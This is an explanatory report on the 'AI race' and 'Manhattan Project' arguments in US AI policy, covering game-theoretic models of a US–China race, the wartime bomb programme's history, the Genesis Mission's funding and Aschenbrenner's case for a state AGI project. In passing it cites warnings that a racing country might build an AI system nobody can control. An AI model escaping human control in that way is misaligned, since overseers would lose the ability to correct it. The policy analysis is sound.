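# The "AI race" and "Manhattan Project" arguments for national AI investment, and their effect on infrastructure and regulation

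## What the comparisons claim and the terms they use

Politicians and technology companies often use comparisons to argue for building artificial intelligence (AI) quickly and against slowing or regulating it. Three recur in the American debate: the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945; earlier industrial revolutions; and a race against China. Officials have used these comparisons, sometimes two or three at once, in decisions about data centres, chip exports and state law, although the comparisons do not all support the same decisions.

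The race with China is currently the most prominent comparison. In September 2026 a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). His remark implies that China also wants to win, that one country can win, and that the United States might lose if it slows down. Evidence can count for or against each of these claims. The race argument uses competition with China as a reason to build AI faster or regulate it less.

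### Who pays, who controls the work, how fast to go

The Manhattan Project comparison is the claim that AI needs, or already has, an effort like the wartime bomb programme. Taken literally, it implies that the state funds and owns the work, decides who may see it, and moves as fast as money and people allow, because an enemy may succeed first. A commission that advises Congress on China took the comparison nearly literally in 2024, when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI).

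AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, but definitions vary. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires it to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive field. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) requires only that it can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts at nearly everything.

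*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The same differences recur across these works. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Private companies also lead AI research, whereas the state took control of the bomb early. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, mainly as a source of concepts and warnings. The difference in ownership matters here because people who invoke the bomb programme today usually ask for the same urgency on behalf of companies that the state does not own.

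The industrial comparison implies nearly the opposite. Private investors pay, many firms own the results, and most of the gain arrives later, as users reorganise their work around the new technology. On this view, the state's main job is to avoid interfering. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, a commentary from a conservative think tank, makes a similar argument. It predicts productivity gains far larger than the immediate effects of construction, and warns that a bureaucratic "safety" mindset could put trillions of dollars of investment at risk.

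In the race comparison, the United States is moving fast enough only if it is moving faster than China. The comparison doesn't specify who should pay, but under current American policy companies mostly build with their own money, while the government removes obstacles at home and withholds technology from China. Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and compared the contest to the space race. They object that AI has no finish line comparable to reaching the Moon.

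### The four claims

Competition with China supports "build faster, regulate less" only if four claims are true together:

1. The rival is racing for the same goal.
2. Being first brings a lasting advantage.
3. Rules or delay at home cost the lead.
4. More building and spending buys the lead.

Claims 1 and 2 together imply that the lead is worth defending. The argument against regulation adds claim 3, and the argument for spending adds claim 4.

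A hypothetical law shows how the argument depends on each of the four claims. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and a new law requires companies to give every major model to outside testers for two months before release. If all four claims hold, the law could use up a third of a lead that matters, and repealing it makes some sense. If claim 3 is false, because companies keep training the next model while the testers examine the last one, customers wait two months longer but the research lead is still six months, and repealing the law would not increase it. If claim 2 is false, because followers copy every advance within months whatever the leader does, the law reduces sales somewhat, and Congress can weigh the lost sales against the harm the testers might prevent, as it does with medicines. If China is not racing (claim 1), the lead is not in danger. If only claim 4 is false,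 the argument against the law still holds, but the argument for subsidising data centres does not.

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that even if all four claims are true, the case for deregulation also needs a premise that its supporters seldom state, that the extra speed would do more for national security than the abandoned safeguards would have done. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it would do less, because a racing country may lose anyway, provoke a war, or build a system that nobody can control.

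The best answer to them comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" is itself a safety measure, because the leader can use part of it to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the government would be willing to use the lead that way and that China would not strike first. If a lead is valuable because it gives the leader time to be careful, the leader also has to slow down at some point, which people who make the race argument rarely accept.

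The plainest objection to the first of the four claims is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win (*The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and are running "several different AI races", mainly to use AI in industry and services.

Critics argue that a lead in AI may not last because knowledge spreads quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but kept its methods secret. Arbel and Tokson note that four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that worked the same way, and that the release of o1 had shown competitors the approach worked. But they concede that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced machines for printing chips,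 where the advantage lies in factories and unwritten know-how.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, modelled the question by simulating two competing economies thousands of times under different assumptions. In some runs, imitation eroded the early lead. In others, the leader's wider use of AI produced better AI and more money to invest, and a modest lead grew into dominance, even without AI that improves itself. Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that it stays under control, so the simulations show that lasting dominance is possible under those conditions, but not how likely it is. The evidence does not settle Claim 2 either way.

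Claim 3 is the one politicians state most often. In November 2025 Trump warned that separate state rules could let China overtake the US, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). Abiri counters that good rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, so this is a reasonable guess about AI rather than a finding. The effect must depend heavily on the particular rule.

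### Compute, models and the laws that govern them

Claim 4 is largely about compute, which is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the AI company Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

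Data centres are the buildings that house, power and cool these chips. The largest American ones now draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. Capital spending is the money companies put into lasting assets like these. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned a little over $53 billion across three years. Yet he puts the best Chinese models only "several months or more" behind.

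A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Most American companies keep their frontier models closed and charge for access over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download the model, adapt it and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot take back copies that have been downloaded. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

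Export controls are government limits on selling listed goods abroad. In this debate, the goods are mainly AI chips and the machines used to make them. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Preemption means that a federal law or action overrides state laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a form of preemption, a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, but the final act did not include it. Supporters of preemption prefer one national standard to fifty state standards. A freeze without a national standard is a different proposal, because it would leave AI largely without rules.

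### What "winning" means

People who agree that America must win often have different prizes in mind.

If winning means reaching AGI first, compute matters most, and Chan told Congress that the United States would then hold the decisive advantage. A government with this goal would steer chips and electricity to the few companies at the frontier and keep chips and model weights from China. It would also spend heavily on security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place the AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale for protection against theft, and only the top level would stop a determined state.

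Winning can also mean adoption, the spread of AI through an economy. The writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, doubts that any single breakthrough will decide the competition and would rather America "win the AI future". For that he wants more electricity, a stronger manufacturing base, and companies and workers who make real use of the technology. Dropping a safety rule for frontier models does little to achieve any of these.

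A third prize is the world market. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA complains that there are so many AI statistics, and so little agreement on which matter, that people can support any story about who is ahead by choosing carefully among them. He considers company revenue and market share the most reliable measures. A government that accepts these measures will want its companies to sell abroad, and NYU DRI's *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* accordingly favours "calibrated" controls that keep foreign markets open to American suppliers.

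Some race arguments are about military advantage. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that in military AI "speed wins". Policies based on this argument cover what the armed forces buy and test, and which foreign armies can get the same tools. Military advantage may have little to do with owning the best model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view that military strength rests mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, in which case factories matter more than models.

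These aims conflict over chips. At a conference in September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed selling advanced chips to China. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, also wanted America to win and agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under control, but she saw an opportunity in getting American technology "out into the world", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Open-weight models raise the same conflict because publishing them gains users abroad but also gives a rival something to study. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts five races with China and judges the American position in four of them "far more precarious" than in the sprint for AGI.

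### The prisoner's dilemma and the security dilemma

Supporters of racing often grant that it is dangerous but say that America has no choice. They are reasoning from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with small payoffs, shown here with the two countries in place of their Agents A and B. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

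| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| **US races** | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

If China holds back, America gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. America does better by racing either way. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

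The result depends on the payoff of 4 for winning the race, which expresses claim 2 as a number. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower it to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser, and they lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing still never does worse than restraint in their revised table. More importantly, neither country now gains by breaking mutual restraint. If the payoff for winning falls further, to 2, each country prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also disputes the usual label.

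Abraham and colleagues reach a compatible result with a more formal model, in which two countries choose simultaneously between a normal and an accelerated programme. Both tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of the two countries will build AGI, so their model can show what follows from a race but not whether there is one.

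In a security dilemma, one state takes steps to protect itself, another fearfully misreads them as a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. Abraham and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, add that this happens most easily when nobody can tell offensive from defensive capabilities. AI fits that description well because a foreign observer who sees a new data centre cannot easily know whether it will run office software or serve an army.

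American policy can make claim 1 true. If the United States builds and spends as though China were racing for AGI, China has a reason to start, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy. They deny that any country is yet certain to race no matter what, and think that what the United States does will affect whether China ever is. They do not say that restraint would be right against a rival that was certain to race.

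## The Manhattan Project and the Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. He called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The department has a better claim to the comparison than most, because it descends from the wartime programme and still runs laboratories that grew out of it. But the history supports the race argument less than people who invoke it tend to assume, because Germany had dropped out of the wartime race years before the bomb was ready.

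### Fear of a German bomb

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938. Physicists elsewhere soon realised that a chain reaction in uranium might release enough energy for a bomb. Several of them had fled the Nazis and knew the German scientists who might build one. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. They warned him that such bombs were conceivable, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

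This was thin evidence of a German programme, but the fear was reasonable. Scientists in Germany had discovered fission, and the country had a strong chemical industry and one of the world's best theoretical physicists, Werner Heisenberg.

The US government moved slowly at first, and its first grant for the work was $6,000. It committed to the effort only in 1941, after a British committee concluded that a bomb could be built in time to affect the war. The army took over in 1942 and that September appointed Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, to lead the project.

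### Cost, workforce and army control

Groves had to deliver one thing, a bomb that an aircraft could carry. The hardest part was making enough uranium-235 or plutonium, the materials that sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nobody knew which method would work on an industrial scale, so Groves built plants for several methods at once and accepted that he would waste some of the money.

*Atomic Audit* (Schwartz et al., 1998) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project through 1945 at about $1.9 billion. More than four fifths went to the factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the weapon, received about 4%. Measured by spending, the project was mostly construction, and in that respect it resembles today's AI industry.

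American GDP was then about $225 billion a year, so the whole project cost a little over 0.8% of one year's output. The most expensive year came to about 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending, according to Deborah Stine's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). About 125,000 people worked on the project at its peak in mid-1944, most of them in construction. Turnover was very high, and the historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people worked on it at some point.

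The army hid the money inside larger appropriations and told only a few congressional leaders what it was for. Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war contracts, not to investigate the plants. Truman learned the full story only after he became president in April 1945. Most workers knew only what their own tasks required, and many at Oak Ridge did not know what their machines were making.

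Private companies did much of the work, on the government's terms. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and it gave up any claim to the patents.

### The race that Germany had left

Groves also wanted to know how far the Germans had got. He sent an intelligence team, code-named Alsos, behind the advancing Allied armies to find German laboratories, papers and scientists. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist, was its scientific head.

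In Strasbourg in November 1944, Goudsmit read the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a colleague of Heisenberg, and concluded that Germany was far from building a bomb. The following April the team reached the town of Haigerloch, in south-west Germany, and found Heisenberg's last experimental reactor in a cave. It had never sustained a chain reaction. German officials had considered a full bomb programme in 1942, decided that it could not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and kept the research small. They spent the equivalent of about $2 million on it, roughly a thousandth of what the United States spent.

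Germany therefore gave up on a wartime bomb in the same year that Groves took charge. Claim 1, that the rival is racing for the same goal, was false for almost all the time that the Manhattan Project was large. The Allies could not have known this in 1942, and wrongly assuming that Germany was not racing might have let Hitler get the bomb first, so starting the project was defensible given what they knew. They needed a different justification to continue after November 1944.

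One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, did leave. A Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, he had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he resigned when he heard late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he described why his colleagues stayed. Many wanted to find out whether the theory was right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalled, some forty years later, that Groves had remarked at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

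The planners were considering Japan well before Alsos reported. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, as a first target, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that they might use the weapon against Japan. Germany surrendered in May 1945, Groves's scientists tested the first bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japanese cities in August.

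Japan was not close to a bomb of its own, but American leaders wanted to end the war without an invasion, and some also wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. They also had a domestic motive to continue. James Byrnes, who ran the wartime economy, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that Congress would investigate relentlessly if so much spending produced nothing. By the time the race with Germany, the original reason for the project, was over, officials had these other reasons to continue, as well as a large staff and $2 billion in spending to account for. If the same happens with AI, better evidence about China's aims may come too late to have much effect.

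The record on claim 2, that being first brings a lasting advantage, is mixed. The United States used its atomic monopoly against an enemy that was already losing. Its advantage over the Soviet Union, its main rival after 1945, lasted four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, despite secrecy that kept most of Congress from knowing about the project.

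The wartime project is better evidence for claim 4. Groves spent more to finish sooner, building plants in parallel that a cautious manager would have built in sequence. But the rival programme spent a thousandth as much, so the project is weak evidence of what extra spending achieves against a rival that is making a serious effort.

### What Trump ordered

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), begins with the race argument. Trump declares that America is in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and lists what his administration has done to win it. Unlike Einstein and Szilard, who wrote about Germany and its uranium, he doesn't name a rival, so readers have to infer from other sources that he means China.

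Trump told the Secretary of Energy to build an American Science and Security Platform. It is meant to connect the department's supercomputers and commercial cloud computing with federal scientific datasets, AI models trained for particular sciences, and laboratories where robots run experiments. For example, a chemist might use it to find a better way to extract rare-earth elements. A model trained on federal chemistry data would suggest molecules, a supercomputer would simulate the promising ones, and a robotic laboratory would make and test the best few. The results would then be added to the model's training data.

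The order set these deadlines for the Secretary:

| Time from the order | Task |
|---|---|
| 60 days | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges |
| 90 days | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 120 days | Identify a first set of data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 days | Review which laboratories can run AI-directed experiments |
| 270 days | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
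| 1 year | Report to the president on progress |

Most of these tasks involve listing and planning, which a department can do with its existing staff. Only the 270-day task requires something to work, and Trump made it "subject to available appropriations". He repeated that condition six more times. A president cannot appropriate money by executive order, so the pace of Genesis depends heavily on Congress.

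*DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the department published a list of 26 challenges on 12 February 2026. They cover energy, materials, biology and national security. The overall aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the programme, gave more specific targets: quantum computers that are not prone to errors in 2028, commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 scientists and engineers trained within a decade.

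Companies have been part of the plan from the start. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

### The money

Congress gave the department $150 million in July 2025, before Genesis existed, to prepare scientific data and AI models. In December the department announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at its national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). It followed with a $293 million call for proposals in March 2026.

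In July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced the largest figure, saying that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that the programme had by then selected 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. The $5 billion probably includes some of the earlier sums, so adding them together would count some money twice. The commitment is also not necessarily new money, because agencies can commit only what Congress gives them and may be moving or relabelling funds that would have gone to research anyway.

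The 2027 budget request is a better test of priorities. The administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to oversee Genesis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). It proposed to take this money from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law. It also proposed to cut the Energy Department's Office of Science, a major funder of American physics, by $1.1 billion, or 13%. For work on nuclear weapons, it asked for an extra $7.1 billion, almost six times the sum for the Genesis office.

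The House Appropriations Committee was willing to fund Genesis within the existing science budget, but not to create a separate fund at that budget's expense. Its bill left out the $1.2 billion transfer and rejected the cut to the Office of Science, which would receive $8.525 billion, $125 million more than its figure for 2026. The committee's summary of the bill lists Genesis among the AI efforts that would receive more support. The committee also asked the department for more detail on costs and infrastructure (Villafranca, 2026, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*).

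The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not publish its own energy and water bill until 12 November. By then, Congress had passed a stopgap to keep the government running until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Because stopgaps mostly continue the previous year's spending, Genesis reached its first anniversary without the budget its sponsors had requested.

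In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil acknowledged that Genesis would last only if Congress put more money into research and wrote the programme into law with votes from both parties. Critics told Axios that the administration's research goals are hard to reconcile with its cuts to science agencies. In a November interview for Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Even if he is right, a programme that grows within a flat budget has to displace other spending. The House bill would ease that pressure a little.

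### What the department has delivered

For the anniversary, the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reported 297 research projects at 369 institutions, 20 participating federal agencies, and an expansion of the list of challenges from 26 to 33. Partner companies and other members of a Genesis consortium had contributed $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing. Because these contributions were in kind, their dollar value depends on the prices assigned to them.

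The department also brought a supercomputer called Lux into service at Oak Ridge in less than a year, which is fast for a machine of this kind. Genesis was not solely responsible, because the department and the chipmaker AMD had announced Lux in October 2025, a month before Trump signed the order.

The Genesis Mission projects look like serious research. In one, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed simulation of its demonstration fusion device to improve how the device runs. MIT leads another, which will use AI to speed up calculations about the particles inside atomic nuclei. Both are among 12 larger awards, worth $159 million in total, listed in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Brookhaven National Laboratory leads an effort to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in a day, which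 would help engineers plan new power lines.

The department now uses "Super Intelligence" where its launch statement a year earlier used "artificial intelligence". In these awards, the term covers software for designing enzymes and running particle accelerators, not superintelligence in the usual sense.

It is too early to know whether any of this will double scientific productivity. The milestones the department highlights are mostly inputs, such as projects, institutions and computers, and researchers who won funding in July or October could hardly have produced much by November. A harder problem is that scientific productivity has no agreed measure, so Gil's successors may be unable to show whether they reached the goal, whereas Groves knew within seconds of the July 1945 test whether the bomb worked.

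### The two programmes side by side

| | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One weapon, in time for use in the war | Double the productivity of research within a decade, through 33 challenges |
| Money | About $1.9 billion of public money, 0.4% of GDP in the peak year | More than $5 billion in agency commitments, plus company tools and computing |
| Control | One army officer with authority over sites, contracts and priorities | The Energy Department in its own laboratories; the White House science adviser coordinates other agencies |
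| Secrecy | Extreme, even towards Congress | Public calls and published awards, with restricted access to sensitive data |
| Owner of the result | The government | Depends on the agreement with each partner |

The difference in goals affects what a crash programme can achieve. By 1942 physicists had good reason to think that a bomb would work if someone could make enough of the right material. The main obstacle was industrial, and Groves could address it by building factories. Fusion power, enzyme design and grid planning share no such obstacle. More computing will help with many of them, but progress on some will be limited by experiments, trained people or permits.

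Genesis also differs from the state programme for AGI that the commission on China proposed in 2024. Trump's order does not mention AGI, and the Energy Department is mostly applying AI to science instead of trying to build the most capable general model. If the race with China is a race to AGI, Genesis is at most a supporting effort.

The Genesis Mission is much less secret than the Manhattan Project was, but it is not fully open. The Department of Energy announced a $1 billion research partnership with Japan in June 2026, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors. The Manhattan Project also had foreign partners, Britain and Canada, but the governments kept the partnership secret. Genesis does handle classified and commercially sensitive data, however, and Trump ordered strict vetting of outside users.

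Ownership has received less attention than it deserves. Trump told the Secretary to set "clear policies" on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, including for inventions from AI-directed experiments. Federal scientific data, which Trump's order describes as the largest such collection in the world, is valuable to AI companies. A company that helps a laboratory train a model on it may gain a better product and the government's goodwill as a customer. The exchange could be fair, since the companies bring models and chips that the laboratories lack, but that depends on the terms of each agreement. The government's bargaining position is much weaker than it was with DuPont, which in 1942 had no uranium business to protect and no other customer for plutonium.

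### Wartime spending and private AI spending

People who compare AI to the Manhattan Project often suggest that America should spend on AI as it once spent on the bomb. Private companies already spend more. The table uses Chan's figure for the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2026, and a rounded estimate of $32 trillion for American GDP that year.

| | Spending | One year's GDP | Share |
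|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | about $0.9 billion | about $225 billion | 0.4% |
| Manhattan Project, total to end of 1945 | $1.9 billion | about $225 billion | 0.8% |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 | $650 billion | about $32 trillion | 2.0% |
| Genesis commitments, if agencies spent them all in one year | $5 billion | about $32 trillion | 0.02% |

As a share of the economy, the four companies' planned spending for 2026 was five times what the government spent on the bomb in its most expensive year, and more than twice what it spent on the whole project. Spending on Genesis, even on the generous assumption in the last row, is about a twenty-fifth of the wartime peak. To match that peak today, the government would need to spend about $130 billion a year. Congress gave the entire Energy Department $49 billion for 2026.

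The comparison depends heavily on the measure. Adjusted for consumer prices, the Manhattan Project cost roughly $35 billion, and the four companies' spending in one year is almost 19 times that. As a share of GDP, their spending is a little over twice the project's. The price-adjusted figure indicates how much the money could buy, but the GDP share is a better guide to how large an effort the country made, because the economy was far smaller in 1944.

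These numbers show that AI in America already has funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Anyone who wants public subsidies for data centres therefore needs a reason other than scale, such as research that companies neglect or facilities that the armed forces need but companies will not build.

Comparing spending totals cannot establish that the two efforts are alike. The government spent money to obtain a weapon and expected no revenue, while the four companies expect to recover their spending from customers. Some of the $650 billion will go to warehouses, ordinary cloud services and buildings outside the United States. The companies will use much of the computing capacity to answer customers' requests rather than train new models. Spending on frontier research alone would be a better match for the Manhattan Project, but companies do not report it consistently.

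Equal shares of GDP can also represent very different capacities to build, because a wartime government can obtain resources in ways that a peacetime company cannot. Washington was spending more than 40% of GDP in 1944 and rationing much of what remained. Groves could claim steel and skilled workers ahead of other users. When copper for the magnets at Oak Ridge ran short, the Treasury lent him about 13,000 tonnes of silver. A company that cannot get a grid connection in a peacetime economy has no comparable government help.

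A spending figure cannot establish claim 4 either. Without the American companies' heavy spending, their lead over China might be smaller, or China might be ahead. Finding out would require an estimate of what one more data centre adds, and the Manhattan Project doesn't provide one.

### The case for comparing urgency alone

Defenders of the order can reply that most of these differences are irrelevant. Trump compared the urgency and ambition of the two programmes. He did not propose army control, secret cities or a single product, which would probably make a science programme worse. On this reading, the Manhattan Project is a precedent for getting government, universities and industry to work on the same problem at the same time.

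There is a good case for that kind of coordination. Federal scientific data is spread across many agencies and laboratories, and researchers collected much of it long before anyone thought of training AI on it. A laboratory has little reason to put its records into a format that suits another, and no company can make it do so. Gil calls his aim an "Internet of Science". If the department can make the data and machines work together, it will provide something the market was unlikely to. Researchers' demand was also high, with the $293 million call drawing more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, twice as many as any comparable call in the department's history. By July the programme had room for only about one in eighteen.

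The Genesis Mission is more loosely coordinated than the Manhattan Project was. Groves could settle a dispute between contractors or laboratories with an order, whereas Kratsios has to bring agencies together through a council and help them align their programmes "to the extent permitted by law". This is a normal way to run civilian science, and it may be the right one, but it would not suit a project as urgent as the wartime bomb.

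The claim of urgency is less convincing. An administration that thought science faced an emergency comparable to 1942 probably would not propose a 13% cut to its main office for physical science, or fund the emergency programme with money left over from another law. The comparison may still have been politically useful inside government, because it gave Gil a presidential mandate and a reason to ask agencies for money. But the programme could have the same scientific merits under a less dramatic name.

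### When nuclear analogies help

Most researchers who study the nuclear comparison find it useful for some questions and misleading for others. The differences Hatz found, in breadth of use and in ownership, weaken the comparison most when it is used to justify copying nuclear institutions. A policy that depends on the state owning every reactor would be hard to apply to companies that sell AI by subscription.

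The analogy is more useful as evidence of how people behave around a dangerous new technology. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. The plan failed, but serious officials had been willing to consider a radical scheme, which suggests that ideas about AI that seem unrealistic now could quickly become respectable after a shock. Zaidi and Dafoe also found that secrecy made agreement harder. One case cannot establish how common these patterns are, and the Soviet Union under Stalin was an unusually difficult partner.

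Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, examined a longer period and was moderately hopeful. He argued that norms and institutions slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and that organised groups of experts helped bring about arms control. But he also warned, from the record of nuclear accidents, that complicated military systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee, so a promise to keep a human in control may not be enough. This warning applies to AI better than most lessons from nuclear history, because it depends on complexity and haste, which AI shares with nuclear forces.

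Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), the most relevant work on the race argument, compares the overestimation of Germany's atomic bomb program with a later mistake about Soviet missiles. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, shared the fear and worked on nuclear war plans because of it. In 1961, American intelligence concluded that the Soviets had four such missiles, when some air force commanders had expected hundreds. In both cases, intelligent and well-meaning people sped up an arms race because they overestimated the other side.

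Belfield's two cases were chosen because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often such fears are mistaken. The Soviet Union was working on a bomb from the middle of the war, and Americans who doubted that it would soon succeed were proved wrong in 1949. The cases do support putting more effort into finding out what a rival is doing before committing to outrun it. That should be easier with AI than it was for Groves, who had to wait for an army to reach Strasbourg. Anyone can download and test the models that many leading Chinese developers publish. Secret military work would be harder to see, but a project large enough to overtake the American companies would probably need more chips and electricity than it could easily hide.

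## The proposal for a Manhattan Project for general AI

The Genesis Mission applies AI to science. A national programme to build AGI before China does would be closer to the wartime Manhattan Project, and two proposals for this appeared in 2024. In June, Aschenbrenner argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that such a programme was coming and that the country needed it. In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000, recommended that Congress fund such a programme. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on more than 100 interviews, people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner made it mainstream.

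### Aschenbrenner's case for a state project

Aschenbrenner expected AGI around 2027. He predicted that AI would then take over AI research, improve much faster than human researchers could improve it, and reach superintelligence by about 2030. The rest of his argument depends on progress being this fast.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, one of Aschenbrenner's essays, argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how a technological lead can decide a war. The American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqi army in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that the leader could probably find and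 destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

China was behind in 2024, but Aschenbrenner thought it could catch up by making adequate chips, building power stations faster than the United States, and stealing American algorithms. Theft worried him most, because he considered security at the American companies so weak that China could take whatever it wanted.

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner explains why he thinks the state has to lead the race instead of leaving it to private companies. He argues that no company can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service alone, and that competing companies will find it hard to slow down when safety requires it. He thinks only a government can defend data centres against attack and impose rules on other countries after the race. He also considers it absurd to let a chief executive or a nonprofit board command the most powerful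 weapon in the world. This last point doesn't depend on China, so someone who doubts that China is racing could still want elected officials in control.

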